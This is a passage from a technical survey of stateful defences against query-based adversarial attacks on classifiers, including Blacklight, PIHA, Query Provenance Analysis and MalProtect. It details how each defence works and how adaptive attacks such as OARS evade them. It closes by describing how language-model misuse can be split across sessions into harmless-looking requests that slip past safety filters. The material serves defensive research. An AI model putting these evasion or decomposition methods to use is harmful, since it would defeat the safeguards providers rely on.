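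Li and colleagues also object that a ban makes every false alarm worse for the customer, and that searching the history takes longer as it grows. They think this slow search is why the detector has to clear its history so often. But treating each account separately also clears the history, because a new account starts with none.

Newer attacks have made the objection stronger by using fewer queries. When Feng and colleagues ran six attacks against the detector, each succeeded in at least 98% of attempts, using an average of 2 to 21 accounts. These averages include one account used to find out how the defence responds. The two attacks most comparable to those in the 2019 results receive only labels and aim for a chosen class. They needed 19 and 21 accounts, although Feng and colleagues measured image distortion differently. SurFree, which also receives only labels but accepts any wrong one,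 needed three.

The shortest attack, Square, uses confidence scores and took 67 queries, about 50 of them to examine the defence. The attack itself therefore usually ended before the detector could judge any query. Comparing each query with fewer than 50 neighbours would allow earlier alarms, but Feng and colleagues conclude from the 2019 analysis that this would drastically increase false positives.

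The remaining protection depends on the price of an account. At $15 each, 21 accounts cost $315 and three cost $45. *Query Provenance Analysis* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) assumes that switching accounts costs an attacker almost nothing. If so, a provider has to search for near-copies across all accounts.

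## Searching all accounts' history for near-duplicate queries

A provider that expects attackers to switch accounts can treat all its customers' queries as one cohort. The detector compares each new query with recent queries from every account, so switching accounts doesn't remove an attacker's recent queries from the comparison. Blacklight, which Li and colleagues first posted in June 2020, works this way.

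The main obstacle is speed. Li and colleagues ran the 2019 per-account detector with all queries assigned to a single account. With a million small images in its history, that detector took 12 seconds to check each new query, 240 times as long as the classifier took to label it. PRADA took 3.4 seconds. Blacklight is much faster because it reduces each image to a short fingerprint and looks up matching fingerprints directly.

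### How Blacklight makes a fingerprint

For each new image, Blacklight does the following:

1. It rounds the pixel values coarsely. To each value it adds a secret random number, called a salt, and wraps the result around at 255. It then divides by 50 and drops the remainder, which leaves a whole number from 0 to 5.
2. It lays the rounded values out in one long row and cuts the row into overlapping segments, each starting one value after the last. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, which give 3,053 segments of 20. For ImageNet, the segments are 50 values long.
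3. It applies a hash function to each segment, together with another secret salt. A hash function turns its input into a number that looks random. The same segment always gives the same number, but changing a single value gives an unrelated one, and nobody can feasibly work backwards from the number to the segment.
4. It keeps the 50 largest numbers as the fingerprint.
5. It flags the image if any stored fingerprint shares more than 25 of these 50 hashes.

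This example uses a row of eight pixels with segments of three values, keeps the three largest hashes, and leaves out the salt for the pixels. The original values are 12, 60, 130, 210, 180, 90, 40 and 155, which round to 0, 1, 2, 4, 3, 1, 0 and 3. An attacker changes every pixel slightly, to 15, 57, 133, 206, 184, 93, 44 and 148. After rounding, only the last value is different, a 2 instead of a 3. The hashes below are invented.

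| Segment in the original | Hash | Segment in the altered copy | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 1 2 | 7310 | 0 1 2 | 7310 |
| 1 2 4 | 2984 | 1 2 4 | 2984 |
| 2 4 3 | 9127 | 2 4 3 | 9127 |
| 4 3 1 | 5561 | 4 3 1 | 5561 |
| 3 1 0 | 1438 | 3 1 0 | 1438 |
| 1 0 3 | 8206 | 1 0 2 | 3349 |

The original's fingerprint is 9127, 8206 and 7310, and the copy's is 9127, 7310 and 5561. They share two of three hashes, more than half, so the detector flags the copy.

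Because Blacklight keeps each image's largest hashes, similar images mostly keep the same ones. If it instead picked 50 segments at random for each image, the selections for even two identical CIFAR-10 images would share only about one segment on average. The attacker can't predict which segments will count without knowing the hashes.

The salt added to the pixel values hides where the rounding boundaries lie. Without it, an attacker would know that 148 and 155 fall on opposite sides of a boundary. With a salt of 20, these values become 168 and 175, which both round to 3.

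The fingerprint works much like a random sample of the segments. If two images have 90% of their segments in common, they share roughly 45 of the 50 hashes. For images with *N* segments each, of which *D* differ, Li and colleagues prove that

P(match) ≤ Σ C(*N* − *D*, *k*) · C(*D*, 50 − *k*) / C(*N*, 50), summed over *k* from 26 to 50

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. For CIFAR-10 images with 30% of their segments in common, this limit is about 0.1%. A match therefore depends on whether more than about half of the segments agree.

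### Why the search stays fast

Blacklight stores the fingerprints in a hash table, which works like the index of a book. Each hash has an entry listing the images whose fingerprints contain it, and the computer uses the hash's value to find that entry. For a new image, Blacklight looks up 50 entries and counts how often each stored image appears in them. Any image that appears more than 25 times is a match.

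The number of lookups is always 50, whether the store holds a thousand images or a million. The lists can grow if many images share a segment, such as a stretch of plain white background, so search time is constant only on average.

Li and colleagues found that checking a CIFAR-10 image against a million stored queries took 4 to 8 milliseconds on a desktop computer, while the classifier took 50. Computing the hashes took up almost all of the checking time. A graphics processor version took 0.4 milliseconds for a CIFAR-10 image and 20 for an ImageNet image.

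### How well it stopped ordinary attacks

In the final version of their paper, published in 2022, Li and colleagues tested eight attacks on classifiers for MNIST digits, German traffic signs, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They ran each attack from 1,000 starting images, or 500 for ImageNet, and stopped it after 100,000 queries. The attacker kept sending queries after every refusal. The table compares the CIFAR-10 results with those of the per-account detector. HSJA, QEBA and the policy-driven attack build on the Boundary attack and are faster, and ECO uses confidence scores.

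| Attack | Average queries, no defence | Queries answered before Blacklight's first alarm | Attack queries Blacklight flagged | Attack queries the per-account detector flagged | Success against the per-account detector, using new accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES, with scores | 12,621 | 2 | 98.3% | 1.8% | 97% |
| NES, labels only | 67,126 | 2 | 98.7% | 1.3% | 85% |
| Boundary | 6,082 | 25 | 64.4% | 1.0% | 86% |
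| ECO | 16,887 | 2 | 99.4% | 1.8% | 88% |
| HSJA | 1,205 | 7 | 97.1% | 1.7% | 100% |
| QEBA | 1,009 | 6 | 96.9% | 1.6% | 100% |
| SurFree | 1,396 | 8 | 96.8% | 1.9% | 100% |
| Policy-driven | 1,198 | 7 | 97.3% | 2.1% | 98% |

No attack succeeded against Blacklight on any of the four datasets. In a few cases this means little, because the attack rarely worked even without a defence. The label-only version of NES, for example, succeeded on only 1% of MNIST digits. But most of the attacks usually succeeded against the undefended CIFAR-10 and ImageNet models.

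The Boundary attack received answers to about a third of its CIFAR-10 queries because it starts far from its goal and approaches slowly, so its early queries differ more. It still did not finish, even when Li and colleagues allowed it a million queries.

Blacklight also worked on text. To fingerprint a film review, it replaces each word with a list of numbers representing the word's meaning, then rounds and hashes the numbers as it does pixels. It flagged over 99% of the queries in three attacks on a review classifier, with a false positive rate of 0.49%.

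### Refusing queries instead of banning accounts

When Blacklight finds a match, it rejects the query but leaves the account open, because bans harm innocent customers and barely slow an attacker with spare accounts. Li and colleagues also considered returning misleading answers, but these take extra computation, and the provider would have to make sure none of them helped the attacker.

Refusing flagged queries stops an attack only if the detector flags nearly all of the attack's queries. The per-account detector flagged about 1% to 2% of them, so the attacker would still get almost all the answers. Blacklight can flag far more because it keeps its history after an alarm.

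The store of past queries can't grow forever, so the provider has to reset it periodically, for example once a day. A patient attacker can stop at each refusal and continue after the next reset. In simulations on CIFAR-10, the fastest attack, HSJA, needed an average of 1,092 resets to send 1,121 queries. With daily resets, it would take about three years to produce one adversarial example. The Boundary attack would take six years, and the label-only version of NES would take 180 years.

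The defense gives less protection than these figures suggest. The attacker gets roughly one useful answer per image per day, so an attack that needed only 50 queries would take less than two months. An attacker can also work on many unrelated images at once, since the images' fingerprints don't match one another. With 1,000 images in progress, an attacker would average almost one adversarial example a day, even if each took three years.

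Resetting the store weekly would extend the three years to 21, but the provider would have to store seven times as many fingerprints, and innocent customers' queries would be more likely to match an old image by chance.

### Innocent near-copies

With the threshold at 25 shared hashes, Blacklight flagged less than 0.1% of the datasets' ordinary test images. The rate rose to 0.37% when Li and colleagues sent a million ImageNet photos without resetting Blacklight's store. Some increase is expected because each new image has more stored ones to match. If every pair of innocent images had the same small chance of matching, the rate would grow in proportion to the number of stored images, reaching nearly 4% at ten million. Real matches are less evenly spread, so a provider would have to measure the rate at its own scale.

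Li and colleagues also tested pictures likely to look alike. They downloaded 80,000 Flickr photos for each of 20 keywords and found an average false positive rate of 0.37%, ranging from 0.03% for "fly" to 1.01% for "snail". The rate was 1.74% for about 554,000 frames from YouTube videos of celebrities.

But they removed exact duplicates before counting, about 1,000 per Flickr keyword and 33,000 among the video frames. An exact duplicate has the same fingerprint as the original, so Blacklight would flag it. Including the duplicates raises the false positive rate to more than 1.6% for Flickr and about 7% for the videos. On a real service, many people may upload the same popular picture, and Blacklight would answer only the first of them until the next reset.

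Exact copies are easy to accommodate because the provider could return the same answer as before, which tells an attacker nothing new. Near-copies are harder because an attacker would send slightly altered pictures.

Fixed cameras are the worst case. If more than half of the picture is still, more than half of the segments may match between frames, because the coarse rounding removes most of the small differences in brightness. This probably explains why Lee and colleagues found alarms in almost every sequence of camera stills. They also found alarms in 18 of 100 sequences of 50 randomly chosen ImageNet photos, close to the 17 that a rate of 0.37% per photo would produce.

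Refusing a query is a milder penalty than banning an account only if refusals are rare. A customer with a fixed camera could get an answer for the first frame and then have every later frame refused until the scene changed or the query history was reset. Opening another account would not help, since the history covers all accounts.

### What the shared store holds and reveals

Each fingerprint takes 1.6 kilobytes, about three times as much as an encoding in the 2019 detector. A million of them fit in 2 gigabytes. Li and colleagues mention that Facebook's moderation systems process about 300 million images a day, which would produce 480 gigabytes of fingerprints between daily resets. A large company could store that much, but it would also have to share the store among many computers and keep it up to date.

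The store contains hashes, not pictures, so someone who stole it could not simply view customers' photos. But an outsider who already has a picture can test whether it is in the store, as Debenedetti, Severi and colleagues (2023) describe in *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems*. The outsider submits the picture, and a refusal suggests that someone else has recently sent it or a very similar one. A journalist's source might worry, for instance, if an employer could check whether anyone had uploaded a particular leaked document.

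Debenedetti and colleagues tested this on a Blacklight-protected CIFAR-10 service. They submitted 1,000 images that simulated users had already sent and 1,000 that nobody had sent, and the refusals correctly showed which group every image belonged to. One query per image is enough, though an outsider gets only one between resets because the service stores that query too.

The leak is hard to avoid because the defense stops attackers from using multiple accounts by letting one customer's queries affect how the service treats another's. Separate histories would close the leak but let attackers start afresh with each account. As a possible compromise, Debenedetti and colleagues suggest that future work explore refusing a query only after a randomly chosen number of similar ones. This would make a single refusal less informative but give an attacker more answers.

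### PIHA's perceptual hash

Choi, Shin and Choi (2023) propose PIHA, another detector with a shared store. According to Hooda and colleagues, PIHA blurs the image slightly, keeps only the hue of each pixel, and adds up the hues in blocks of seven by seven pixels. It then builds the hash from a local binary pattern, which records whether each block's neighbours have higher or lower values than the block itself. This is a perceptual hash, which describes the visible structure of the image, so similar images get similar hashes. Blacklight's hash function instead gives unrelated numbers for segments that differ at all, so Blacklight tolerates small changes only because of the rounding and because most segments stay the same.

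Hooda and colleagues added random noise to images and compared how often the two detectors recognised the copies at equal false positive rates. PIHA did better on small images. On ImageNet, both did poorly once the noise exceeded about 1% of the pixel range, and PIHA took so long to compute that the researchers tested its false positive rate on 100,000 images instead of a million.

Perceptual hashes can also match too many innocent pictures. Li and colleagues rejected them for Blacklight after one called dhash flagged over 10% of the Flickr photos and 67% of the video frames. PIHA uses a different hash, so these rates don't apply to it, but any hash that matches more heavily altered copies also risks matching more innocent pictures.

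### Attackers who know about Blacklight

To evade Blacklight, an attacker has to make sure that no two queries share more than 25 hashes, while still learning something from the answers. Li and colleagues tried several ways to do this and concluded that the two goals conflict.

In the simplest tests, the attacker added noise to each query or shifted, rotated or enlarged it. Blacklight detected every attack that could still succeed after these changes, as well as every attack that took much larger steps between queries. However, an attack counted as detected if Blacklight flagged even one of its queries, which is a much lower standard than flagging enough of them to stop the attack.

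Allowing more distortion in the final image helped some attacks evade detection. At three times the usual distortion limit, Blacklight detected 75% of Boundary attacks and 55% of HSJA attacks on CIFAR-10. Lowering the threshold from 25 shared hashes to 15 raised these rates to 100% and 80%, with a false positive rate of 0.74%. At four times the usual limit, it still detected only 40% of HSJA attacks.

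In the most demanding test, the attacker knew the rounding step and the segment length, and so could change at least one value in every segment by enough to alter its hash. These queries got past Blacklight, but no attack succeeded within 100,000 queries because the changes were so large that the model's answers revealed little about the boundary near the original image. In an earlier version of this test, Li and colleagues counted how many queries an attacker could make before running out of new changes within the permitted distortion. On CIFAR-10, the attacker ran out after 23 queries when avoiding any shared hash, and after 533 when staying just within the threshold.

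The salt for the pixels also helped stop attackers who first worked out the settings by trial and error. These attackers never succeeded with the salt on, but succeeded up to 25% of the time when Li and colleagues switched it off.

Finally, Li and colleagues simulated attacks far more efficient than those available at the time. They kept only evenly spaced queries from real attacks and treated these as the whole attack. With 50 queries left, Blacklight detected 89% of Boundary attacks and all attacks of the other four types. With ten queries left, detection rates ranged from 31% to 100%. They also considered an attacker who learns as much from each answer as someone with the model's parameters would. One such attack finished in about three queries on average, and Blacklight detected it 81% of the time.

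By 2022, Blacklight appeared to withstand even well-informed attackers, although Li and colleagues warned that a future attack without highly similar queries would evade it. In 2023, Feng and colleagues developed attacks that use refusals as a source of information, raising the success rate against both Blacklight and PIHA from near zero to almost 100% on several datasets.

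## How near-duplicate detectors were evaded and repaired

Feng and colleagues adapted six known attacks and ran them against four detectors, including Blacklight and PIHA. For every combination of detector and dataset, at least one adapted attack succeeded 99% of the time or more. Without the adaptations, the attacks never succeeded against Blacklight.

The jump in attack success from near 0% to almost 100% applies mainly to Blacklight and PIHA, because the other two detectors were already weak. Ordinary attacks could beat Chen and colleagues' per-account detector by switching accounts. IIoT-SDA, which protects a malware classifier for industrial devices, stopped most ordinary attacks, but SurFree beat it 91% of the time.

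### What a refusal reveals

An attacker who gets an answer learns that the query was far enough from every stored one, while a refusal means that it was too close. The attacker can use these responses to estimate the secret threshold and keep later queries just far enough apart. Feng and colleagues call this method oracle-guided adaptive rejection sampling (OARS). Query blinding, the older way of disguising queries, ignores this feedback.

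An attacker using OARS doesn't need to know which detector is in place or how it compares images, so OARS requires much less information than imitating Chen and colleagues' encoder would. Because Blacklight doesn't ban accounts, the attacker also uses only one query for each response.

The table shows how often the adapted attacks succeeded, with the average number of queries per successful attack in brackets. Each attack ran on 100 images, with at most 100,000 queries per image.

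| Attack | Blacklight, CIFAR-10 | Blacklight, ImageNet | PIHA, CIFAR-10 | PIHA, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 99% (1,540) | 100% (10,551) | 83% (1,646) | 92% (8,578) |
| Square | 93% (218) | 84% (173) | 99% (191) | 87% (203) |
| HSJA | 82% (1,615) | 50% (27,620) | 76% (2,811) | 91% (29,998) |
| QEBA | 98% (1,294) | 50% (37,924) | 95% (1,384) | 96% (22,947) |
| SurFree | 81% (145) | 93% (1,006) | 67% (155) | 100% (1,892) |
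| Boundary | 98% (3,302) | 38% (4,262) | 90% (915) | 46% (1,278) |

Most of the successful attacks used fewer than 10,000 queries. At typical prices of $1 to $1.50 per thousand queries, Blacklight added less than a dollar to the cost of the NES attack on CIFAR-10, which takes about 900 queries without a defence. The largest extra cost was about $18, for HSJA on ImageNet. Blacklight's designers had estimated that HSJA would need about three years of daily resets to produce one adversarial CIFAR-10 image, but the adapted version needed no resets.

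The comparison puts ordinary attacks at a slight disadvantage, because Feng and colleagues stopped them at the first refusal. But Blacklight's designers let attackers continue after refusals and also recorded no successes.

### Why a stricter threshold is not enough

The obvious response is to also refuse queries that are less similar to earlier ones. Feng and colleagues tried this with Blacklight by flagging a query if it shared about 15 of 50 hashes with a stored one, instead of about 25. The false positive rate on about a million small images rose from 0.2% to 0.9%. Every adapted attack still succeeded more than 63% of the time, because the attacks adjusted to the new threshold by spreading their queries further apart.

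Other changes to the detector also helped little. With different segment lengths and rounding steps, every attack still succeeded at least 80% of the time. Replacing Blacklight's fingerprint with either of two common perceptual hashes left NES with success rates of 99% and 96%. Running Blacklight and PIHA together reduced some success rates, but they still ranged from 63% to 95%, and a combined detector also produces the false alarms of both.

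A provider could try to hide its refusals by returning random labels. Feng and colleagues object that an attacker might recognise the random answers from their distribution. A random label can also give the attacker the misclassification they want. If someone sends the same photo twice and gets a random wrong label the second time, the service has misclassified an unaltered image.

Hooda and colleagues analyse the trade-off between detection and false alarms mathematically. In their simplest model, the detector rounds every pixel value to the nearest whole number and flags a query whose rounded version matches a stored one. Each innocent image comes from its own normal distribution, centred on a different point of the grid, and counts as a false positive if it rounds to any other point. The attacker adds normally distributed noise to an image. If α is the false positive rate, then

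detection rate ≤ 1 − (1 − α) · P(the noise moves at least one value by more than half a step)

If that probability is 30%, the detector can catch at most about 70.0% of the noisy copies at a false positive rate of 0.1%, 70.3% at 1%, and 73% at 10%. Accepting more false alarms raises the limit, but the amount of noise affects it far more. The published theorem then replaces this probability with the chance that *every* value moves that far. The resulting limit is still valid, but it is almost exactly 100% for an image with thousands of values.

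Their general theorem covers detectors that flag a query when its features lie within a distance τ of a stored query's features. It assumes that the distance between two images' features is always between K_L and K_U times the distance between the images themselves. The proof has three steps:

1. If the detector catches a noisy copy, the noise cannot be longer than τ/K_L.
2. Two innocent images closer together than τ/K_U always trigger an alarm. A low false positive rate therefore requires most pairs of innocent images to be further apart than this.
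3. If *M* is the average distance between two innocent images, Markov's inequality, which limits how often a positive quantity can greatly exceed its average, gives τ ≤ K_U · *M* / (1 − α).

Together, the first and third steps imply that the detection rate can't exceed the probability that the noise has a length of at most (K_U / K_L) · *M* / (1 − α). This is the limit mentioned earlier in connection with camera footage, and it hardly restricts detectors at the noise levels attackers use. On a CIFAR-10 image, noise with a standard deviation of 1% of the pixel range has a length of about 0.55. If two unrelated images typically differ by a quarter of the range at each value, *M* is about 14, so the theorem allows a detection rate of practically 100%.

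The theorem doesn't strictly apply to Blacklight and PIHA, because a tiny change to an image can change its hashes sharply, which violates the assumption about distances. The experiments by Hooda and colleagues are more informative. When they varied the two detectors' thresholds, catching more noisy copies meant wrongly flagging more images at every noise level, and the trade-off got worse as the noise increased.

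Spreading queries out also makes an attack less effective. When Hooda and colleagues estimated the attack direction from noisier queries, following that direction increased the classifier's error less. The OARS results suggest that attackers can usually still succeed despite this loss.

### Judging a graph of related queries

Blacklight and PIHA compare each new query with its single closest match. An attacker who keeps every pair of queries just beyond the threshold therefore escapes, even after sending a thousand moderately similar images. Li and colleagues, a different team from Blacklight's, designed Query Provenance Analysis to detect such an accumulation. It works as follows:

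1. The system starts with about 1,000 innocent queries as separate points in a graph. It adds each new query as a point and finds the most similar earlier one, usually by comparing PIHA hashes.
2. If the similarity is high enough, it links the two. The cut-off is the 90th percentile of similarities among the initial innocent queries, which is much more lenient than a threshold for refusing a query.
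3. It adds up the similarities along all links in each connected group of queries. This sum is the group's anomaly score.
4. It tests whether the highest score is an outlier. If so, it removes that group and tests the next highest.
5. A small neural network examines the shape of each outlying group with more than 15 queries and decides whether it looks like an attack.

The score is a sum because OARS lowers the similarity of individual queries but still needs many of them. Suppose an attacker sends 40 queries, and each one after the first is linked to an earlier query with a similarity of 0.4. The 39 links add up to 15.6. An innocent customer sends three photos of the same shoe, and their two links of 0.7 add up to 1.4. A detector that refuses any query with a similarity above 0.5 would refuse two of the shoe photos and miss the attack, whereas the graph score is much higher for the attack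 than for the shoe photos.

The outlier test, called Grubbs's test, uses the statistic

G = (highest score − mean score) / standard deviation of the scores

and declares an outlier when G exceeds a critical value, here chosen for a 1% significance level. That level holds only if the innocent scores roughly follow a normal distribution. This seems unlikely, since 84% of innocent queries in one experiment had no links at all. In tests without the neural network, the false positive rate averaged 5.3%, so the final step does much of the work.

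The network checks the graph for a pattern common to query-based attacks. An attacker chooses each step by sending variations, which form a cluster. Each new step starts another cluster, so the graph grows as a chain of clusters. Benign queries tend to form small, irregular groups.

With this system in place, OARS attacks succeeded 4.1% of the time on average, compared with 77.6% against Blacklight and 87.7% against PIHA. In one ImageNet example, an adapted NES attack beat Blacklight after 3,075 queries and PIHA after 2,839. Against the graph, it ran out of usable directions after 614 queries, even though no two queries were similar enough to cross the usual threshold.

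The detector did worst on CIFAR-10, where Square succeeded 20% of the time and QEBA 18%. Li and colleagues explain that these attacks sometimes finish within ten queries, before the graph is large enough to judge. For ordinary attacks, the detector raised its first alarm after about 20 queries on average, compared with about five for the older detectors.

The graph also produced far fewer false alarms on video. On frames from 100 videos of faces, it flagged 0.23% of queries, while Blacklight flagged 31.7% and PIHA 23.7%. In its designers' own test, Blacklight had a much lower rate on celebrity videos, even with exact duplicates included, so the two tests must differ in other ways.

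OARS adapts to any refusals it receives, but it is designed to avoid close pairs of queries. Li and colleagues did not test an attack designed to keep the graph's score low or change the graph's shape. They argue that larger steps between queries would make attacks fail more often. The neural network was also trained on examples of the attack algorithms used in the tests, so its performance on an unfamiliar attack is uncertain.

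They also consider an attacker who stops at each alarm and waits for the daily reset. With an average of 6,721 queries per attack and about 20 before each alarm, they calculate that one adversarial example would take 333 days. But the time varies widely between attacks. SurFree needed only 167 queries on CIFAR-10 and triggered its first alarm after about 45, so by the same calculation it would take about four days.

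### Combining several signs of attack on malware classifiers

Similarity between queries is weaker evidence of an attack when the model classifies programs. These classifiers often represent a program as a list of zeros and ones recording which of thousands of features it has, such as a request for a particular permission. An attacker must keep the malicious parts working but can add features from harmless programs, for example in code that never runs. The altered program doesn't have to look convincing to a person, so the attacker's queries can differ greatly from one another without spoiling the attack.

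Rashid and Such (2023), in *MalProtect*, therefore combine several signs of an attack. Their detector keeps the last 10,000 queries from all users and calculates six scores for each new one:

| What the detector measures | What it compares the result with |
|---|---|
| Number of features that differ from the closest stored query | Average difference between training programs |
| Largest number of features shared with any stored query | Average number shared by training programs |
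| Number of features present | Average for training programs |
| Number of features present | Stored queries |
| Autoencoder error | Highest error for any training program |
| Autoencoder error | Stored queries |

The second measurement is useful because the attacker has to keep the same malicious core in every query of an attack, however many harmless features they add. An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses an input and tries to reconstruct it. It learns to do this well for normal programs, so a large reconstruction error suggests an unusual combination of features.

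Most of the scores are percentage differences. If two training programs differ in 50 features on average and the new query differs from its closest match in five, the first score is (50 − 5)/50, or 0.9. For comparisons with stored queries, the score is the percentage by which the new query exceeds a limit of three standard deviations above their mean.

A second model, either a logistic regression or a small neural network, turns the six scores into a decision. Rashid and Such trained it on just over 1,000 simulated examples, some recorded during attacks and some during normal use. The autoencoder error had the most influence on its decisions, and the similarity measures had less.

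When the detector suspects an attack, it returns the verdict "malware". The attacker can't easily tell this from a genuine verdict, so it reveals less than a refusal would. It is also safer than answering with a random label, as an image classifier might, because "malware" is the one verdict that never helps the attacker. The drawback is that the service may call innocent developers' harmless programs malicious.

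Rashid and Such tested the system on two collections of Android apps and one of Windows programs, with six underlying classifiers. An attacker who saw only the verdicts evaded it at most about 18% of the time. The same attack succeeded more than 60% of the time in most tests of three earlier stateful defences: PRADA, a version of Chen and colleagues' detector, and a simple similarity check. The comparison somewhat favours the new system, because Chen and colleagues' detector had to run without the image encoder it was designed to use.

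Attackers with access to the classifier's training data did only slightly better, peaking at about 20%. On the three datasets, the system cut their average success rate from 84% to 13%, from 94% to 5%, and from 91% to 6%. It usually detected an attack after two to seven queries.

Rashid and Such also designed an attack on their own system, assuming an attacker who knew exactly how it worked. This attacker tried to keep the queries different from one another while making each look like a normal program. The attack could be run only on the Android datasets, because the Windows data did not allow the necessary changes. It gained no significant advantage and sometimes did worse than before, probably because it removed some of the features that helped the malware pass as harmless.

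This is stronger evidence than a test with attacks not designed to evade the defence, but it is not conclusive. The attack uses general rules to make queries look normal. An attacker who searched directly for queries that the decision model accepts might do better. The tests also did not include OARS.

Speed is another limitation. Checking a query against 10,000 stored ones took up to about 0.4 to 0.6 seconds. The time grows in proportion to the number of stored queries, so checking against a million would take 40 to 60 seconds without faster hardware or a better search method. Blacklight searches a history of that size in milliseconds.

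### Looking for trends in the model's outputs

Innocent queries, such as frames from camera footage, can resemble one another as closely as attack queries do. In *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks*, Lee, Fang and Chang (2026) use the model's outputs to distinguish the two. An attacker chooses each query based on the model's earlier answers, so the model's confidence in the original label tends to drift as the attack proceeds. The researchers expect its confidence on innocent camera frames to vary without such a trend.

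The first stage of their detector collects similar queries into sequences. It resembles Blacklight but rounds pixel values more coarsely and adds random variation to the rounding. The first stage can flag queries more readily because a later stage filters out false alarms.

The second stage examines any sequence of at least 15 queries. It takes the label that the model gave to the first image and records the probability that the model assigned to this label for every image in the sequence. These probabilities, called soft labels, are available to the provider even if customers receive only the final label. The detector then applies the Ljung–Box test, which checks whether values in a sequence depend on earlier ones:

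Q = *n*(*n* + 2) · Σ *r*ₖ² / (*n* − *k*), summed over *k* from 1 to *h*

Here *n* is the length of the sequence, *h* is the largest gap considered, and *r*ₖ is the correlation between values *k* places apart. If the values are independent, Q approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with *h* degrees of freedom, which gives a p-value. The detector raises an alarm when the p-value is below 0.025.

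Suppose the model's confidence in "dog" falls from 95% to 50% in steps of five points, giving ten values. The correlation between neighbouring values is 0.70. With *h* = 1, Q is 10 · 12 · 0.49 / 9, or 6.5, and the p-value is about 0.01, which would trigger an alarm. If the same values came in the order 70, 75, 95, 60, 50, 90, 85, 55, 65, 80, the correlation would be −0.13, Q would be 0.2, and the p-value would be about 0.63, which would not trigger one.

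Lee and colleagues inserted the first 50 queries of various attacks into a stream of ordinary images and camera stills. Across five attacks, the detector found nearly all the attack queries. Its reported false positive rate was zero on CIFAR-10 and averaged 6% on ImageNet, with a maximum of 9%. Blacklight's false positive rate averaged 31% on CIFAR-10 and 42% on ImageNet. When the researchers tuned Blacklight to avoid false positives, it found only 67% of the attack queries on CIFAR-10 and 54% on ImageNet.

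These rates are useful mainly for comparing the two detectors. The paper defines the false positive rate once as the share of innocent queries that were flagged and once as the share of flagged queries that were innocent. The stream also contained far more camera stills than most services would receive.

The researchers shuffled the camera stills in that test, which would remove any trend from the model's outputs. In a separate test with successive stills, the detector flagged none of 200 sequences, 100 each in the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet tests. This is encouraging, but some innocent footage has trends. If a car slowly approaches a camera or daylight fades, the model's confidence may rise or fall steadily without any attack.

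The evidence on adaptive attackers is weak. Lee and colleagues ran OARS versions of HSJA and the Boundary attack against the first stage alone, using 20 images from each dataset. Neither attack succeeded within 50,000 queries. But these versions also failed every time against Blacklight on CIFAR-10, where Feng and colleagues had reached success rates of 82% and 98%. Lee and colleagues' versions may therefore have been weaker than the originals. No test included an attacker who knew about the second stage and tried to disguise the trend.

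The detector also cannot identify an attack until it has collected 15 similar queries. Query Provenance Analysis has almost the same limitation, so attacks that finish sooner can escape both.

### How strong an attacker a defence should survive

Of the three repairs, only MalProtect faced an attack designed for it, so many researchers would consider the other two unproven. Feng and colleagues compare stateful detectors to earlier defences that looked strong until someone designed an attack for them. They want stronger tests before anyone relies on such systems. Blacklight's record supports their view, since it stopped every attack in 2022 but almost none of the best ones a year later.

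In *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024), Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues argue that this standard has become counterproductive. They trace it to work by Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, who broke many published defences and argued against artificially limiting an attacker's computing power or number of attempts. Eykholt and colleagues say reviewers now expect a defence to survive almost any conceivable attack, while attack papers can assume access that a real attacker would struggle to get. They counted 21 papers on such attacks and four on defences at two leading security conferences in 2023.

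One example is an attack on a hospital system that detects improper access to patient records. The attacker is a doctor or nurse who is assumed to have full access to the detection model. Even in the version with incomplete information, the attacker knows roughly 30% of a week's 82,500 record accesses, or about 24,700. A doctor who saw 20 patients a day would observe about 140 in a week. Anyone with enough access to see the rest of the 24,700 could probably bypass the detector entirely.

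Eykholt and colleagues also think that defenders should be allowed to respond while an attack is under way. In one of their tests, Blacklight had a memory of only 50 queries and detected 87 of 100 Square attacks before they succeeded. An attacker who sent enough innocent queries between attack queries to clear that memory succeeded almost every time. They argue that such evasion still requires money and time, and that a wrong guess about the size of the memory alerts the provider. They apply the same reasoning to OARS, arguing that even a detector that can't stop an attack may slow it enough for someone to intervene.

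Raff, Benaroch and Farris, in *You Don’t Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, make a related argument about cost. They consider a model with accuracy *A* and a more robust version whose accuracy is lower by *z*. A share *p* of all inputs are attacks. They assume that every attack fools the ordinary model, while the robust one makes no more errors on attacks than on other inputs. If all errors cost the same, the ordinary model's error rate is 1 − *A* + *pA* and the robust model's is 1 − *A* + *z*. The robust model is worth using only if

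*z* < *p* · *A*

For a model with 95% accuracy and attacks in 1% of inputs, the robust version can therefore lose at most 0.95 percentage points of accuracy. Chen and colleagues recommended ensemble adversarial training as a defense against transfer attacks, but it lowered accuracy on ordinary images from 92.2% to 85.4%. By this measure, it would be worthwhile only if attacks made up more than about 7.4% of all inputs.

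The result depends heavily on how much harm a successful attack does. If an attack does ten times as much harm as an ordinary error, the acceptable loss in the 95% example rises from 0.95 to about 8.7 percentage points. A bank might reasonably accept that loss to prevent fraud, but the developer of a photo-sorting app would not.

Raff and colleagues recommend cheaper measures for most companies, such as requiring a credit card to sign up, checking whether customers' behaviour fits their stated purpose, and having people relabel a random sample of inputs. They still consider evasion by attackers who can only send queries a realistic threat. They were more dismissive of model theft because they thought building one's own model would usually be easier. The copying campaigns reported in 2026 show the danger of leaving out a defence because an attack seems not worth the effort.

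The objection that attackers are unrealistic hardly applies to OARS, which uses only the answers and refusals that any customer receives. The detector also doesn't slow OARS down much if it adds at most about $18 to the cost of an attack and the attack can finish within a day. The argument for delay is stronger if the provider investigates refusals instead of just issuing them, because OARS has to trigger some refusals to learn from them. Feng and colleagues did not test this response. Its success would depend on how many innocent customers also trigger refusals and whether the provider can connect the attacker's accounts.

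## Language-model misuse split into harmless-looking requests

Near-duplicate detectors rely on attackers sending almost the same input many times. Someone misusing a language model does not have to do this, because they can split a harmful task into requests that each pass a safety filter and are connected by their purpose rather than by similar wording.

*Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difficulty with a harmless project. Someone building a robot might ask separately about battery chemistry, motor torque and sensor calibration. These questions serve one purpose but have almost no words in common, so a fingerprinting method like Blacklight's would find no match. Loosening the threshold enough to match batteries with motors would also match questions from many unrelated customers. A detector has to analyze the requests together to identify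 their combined purpose.

### Rereading the conversation at every turn

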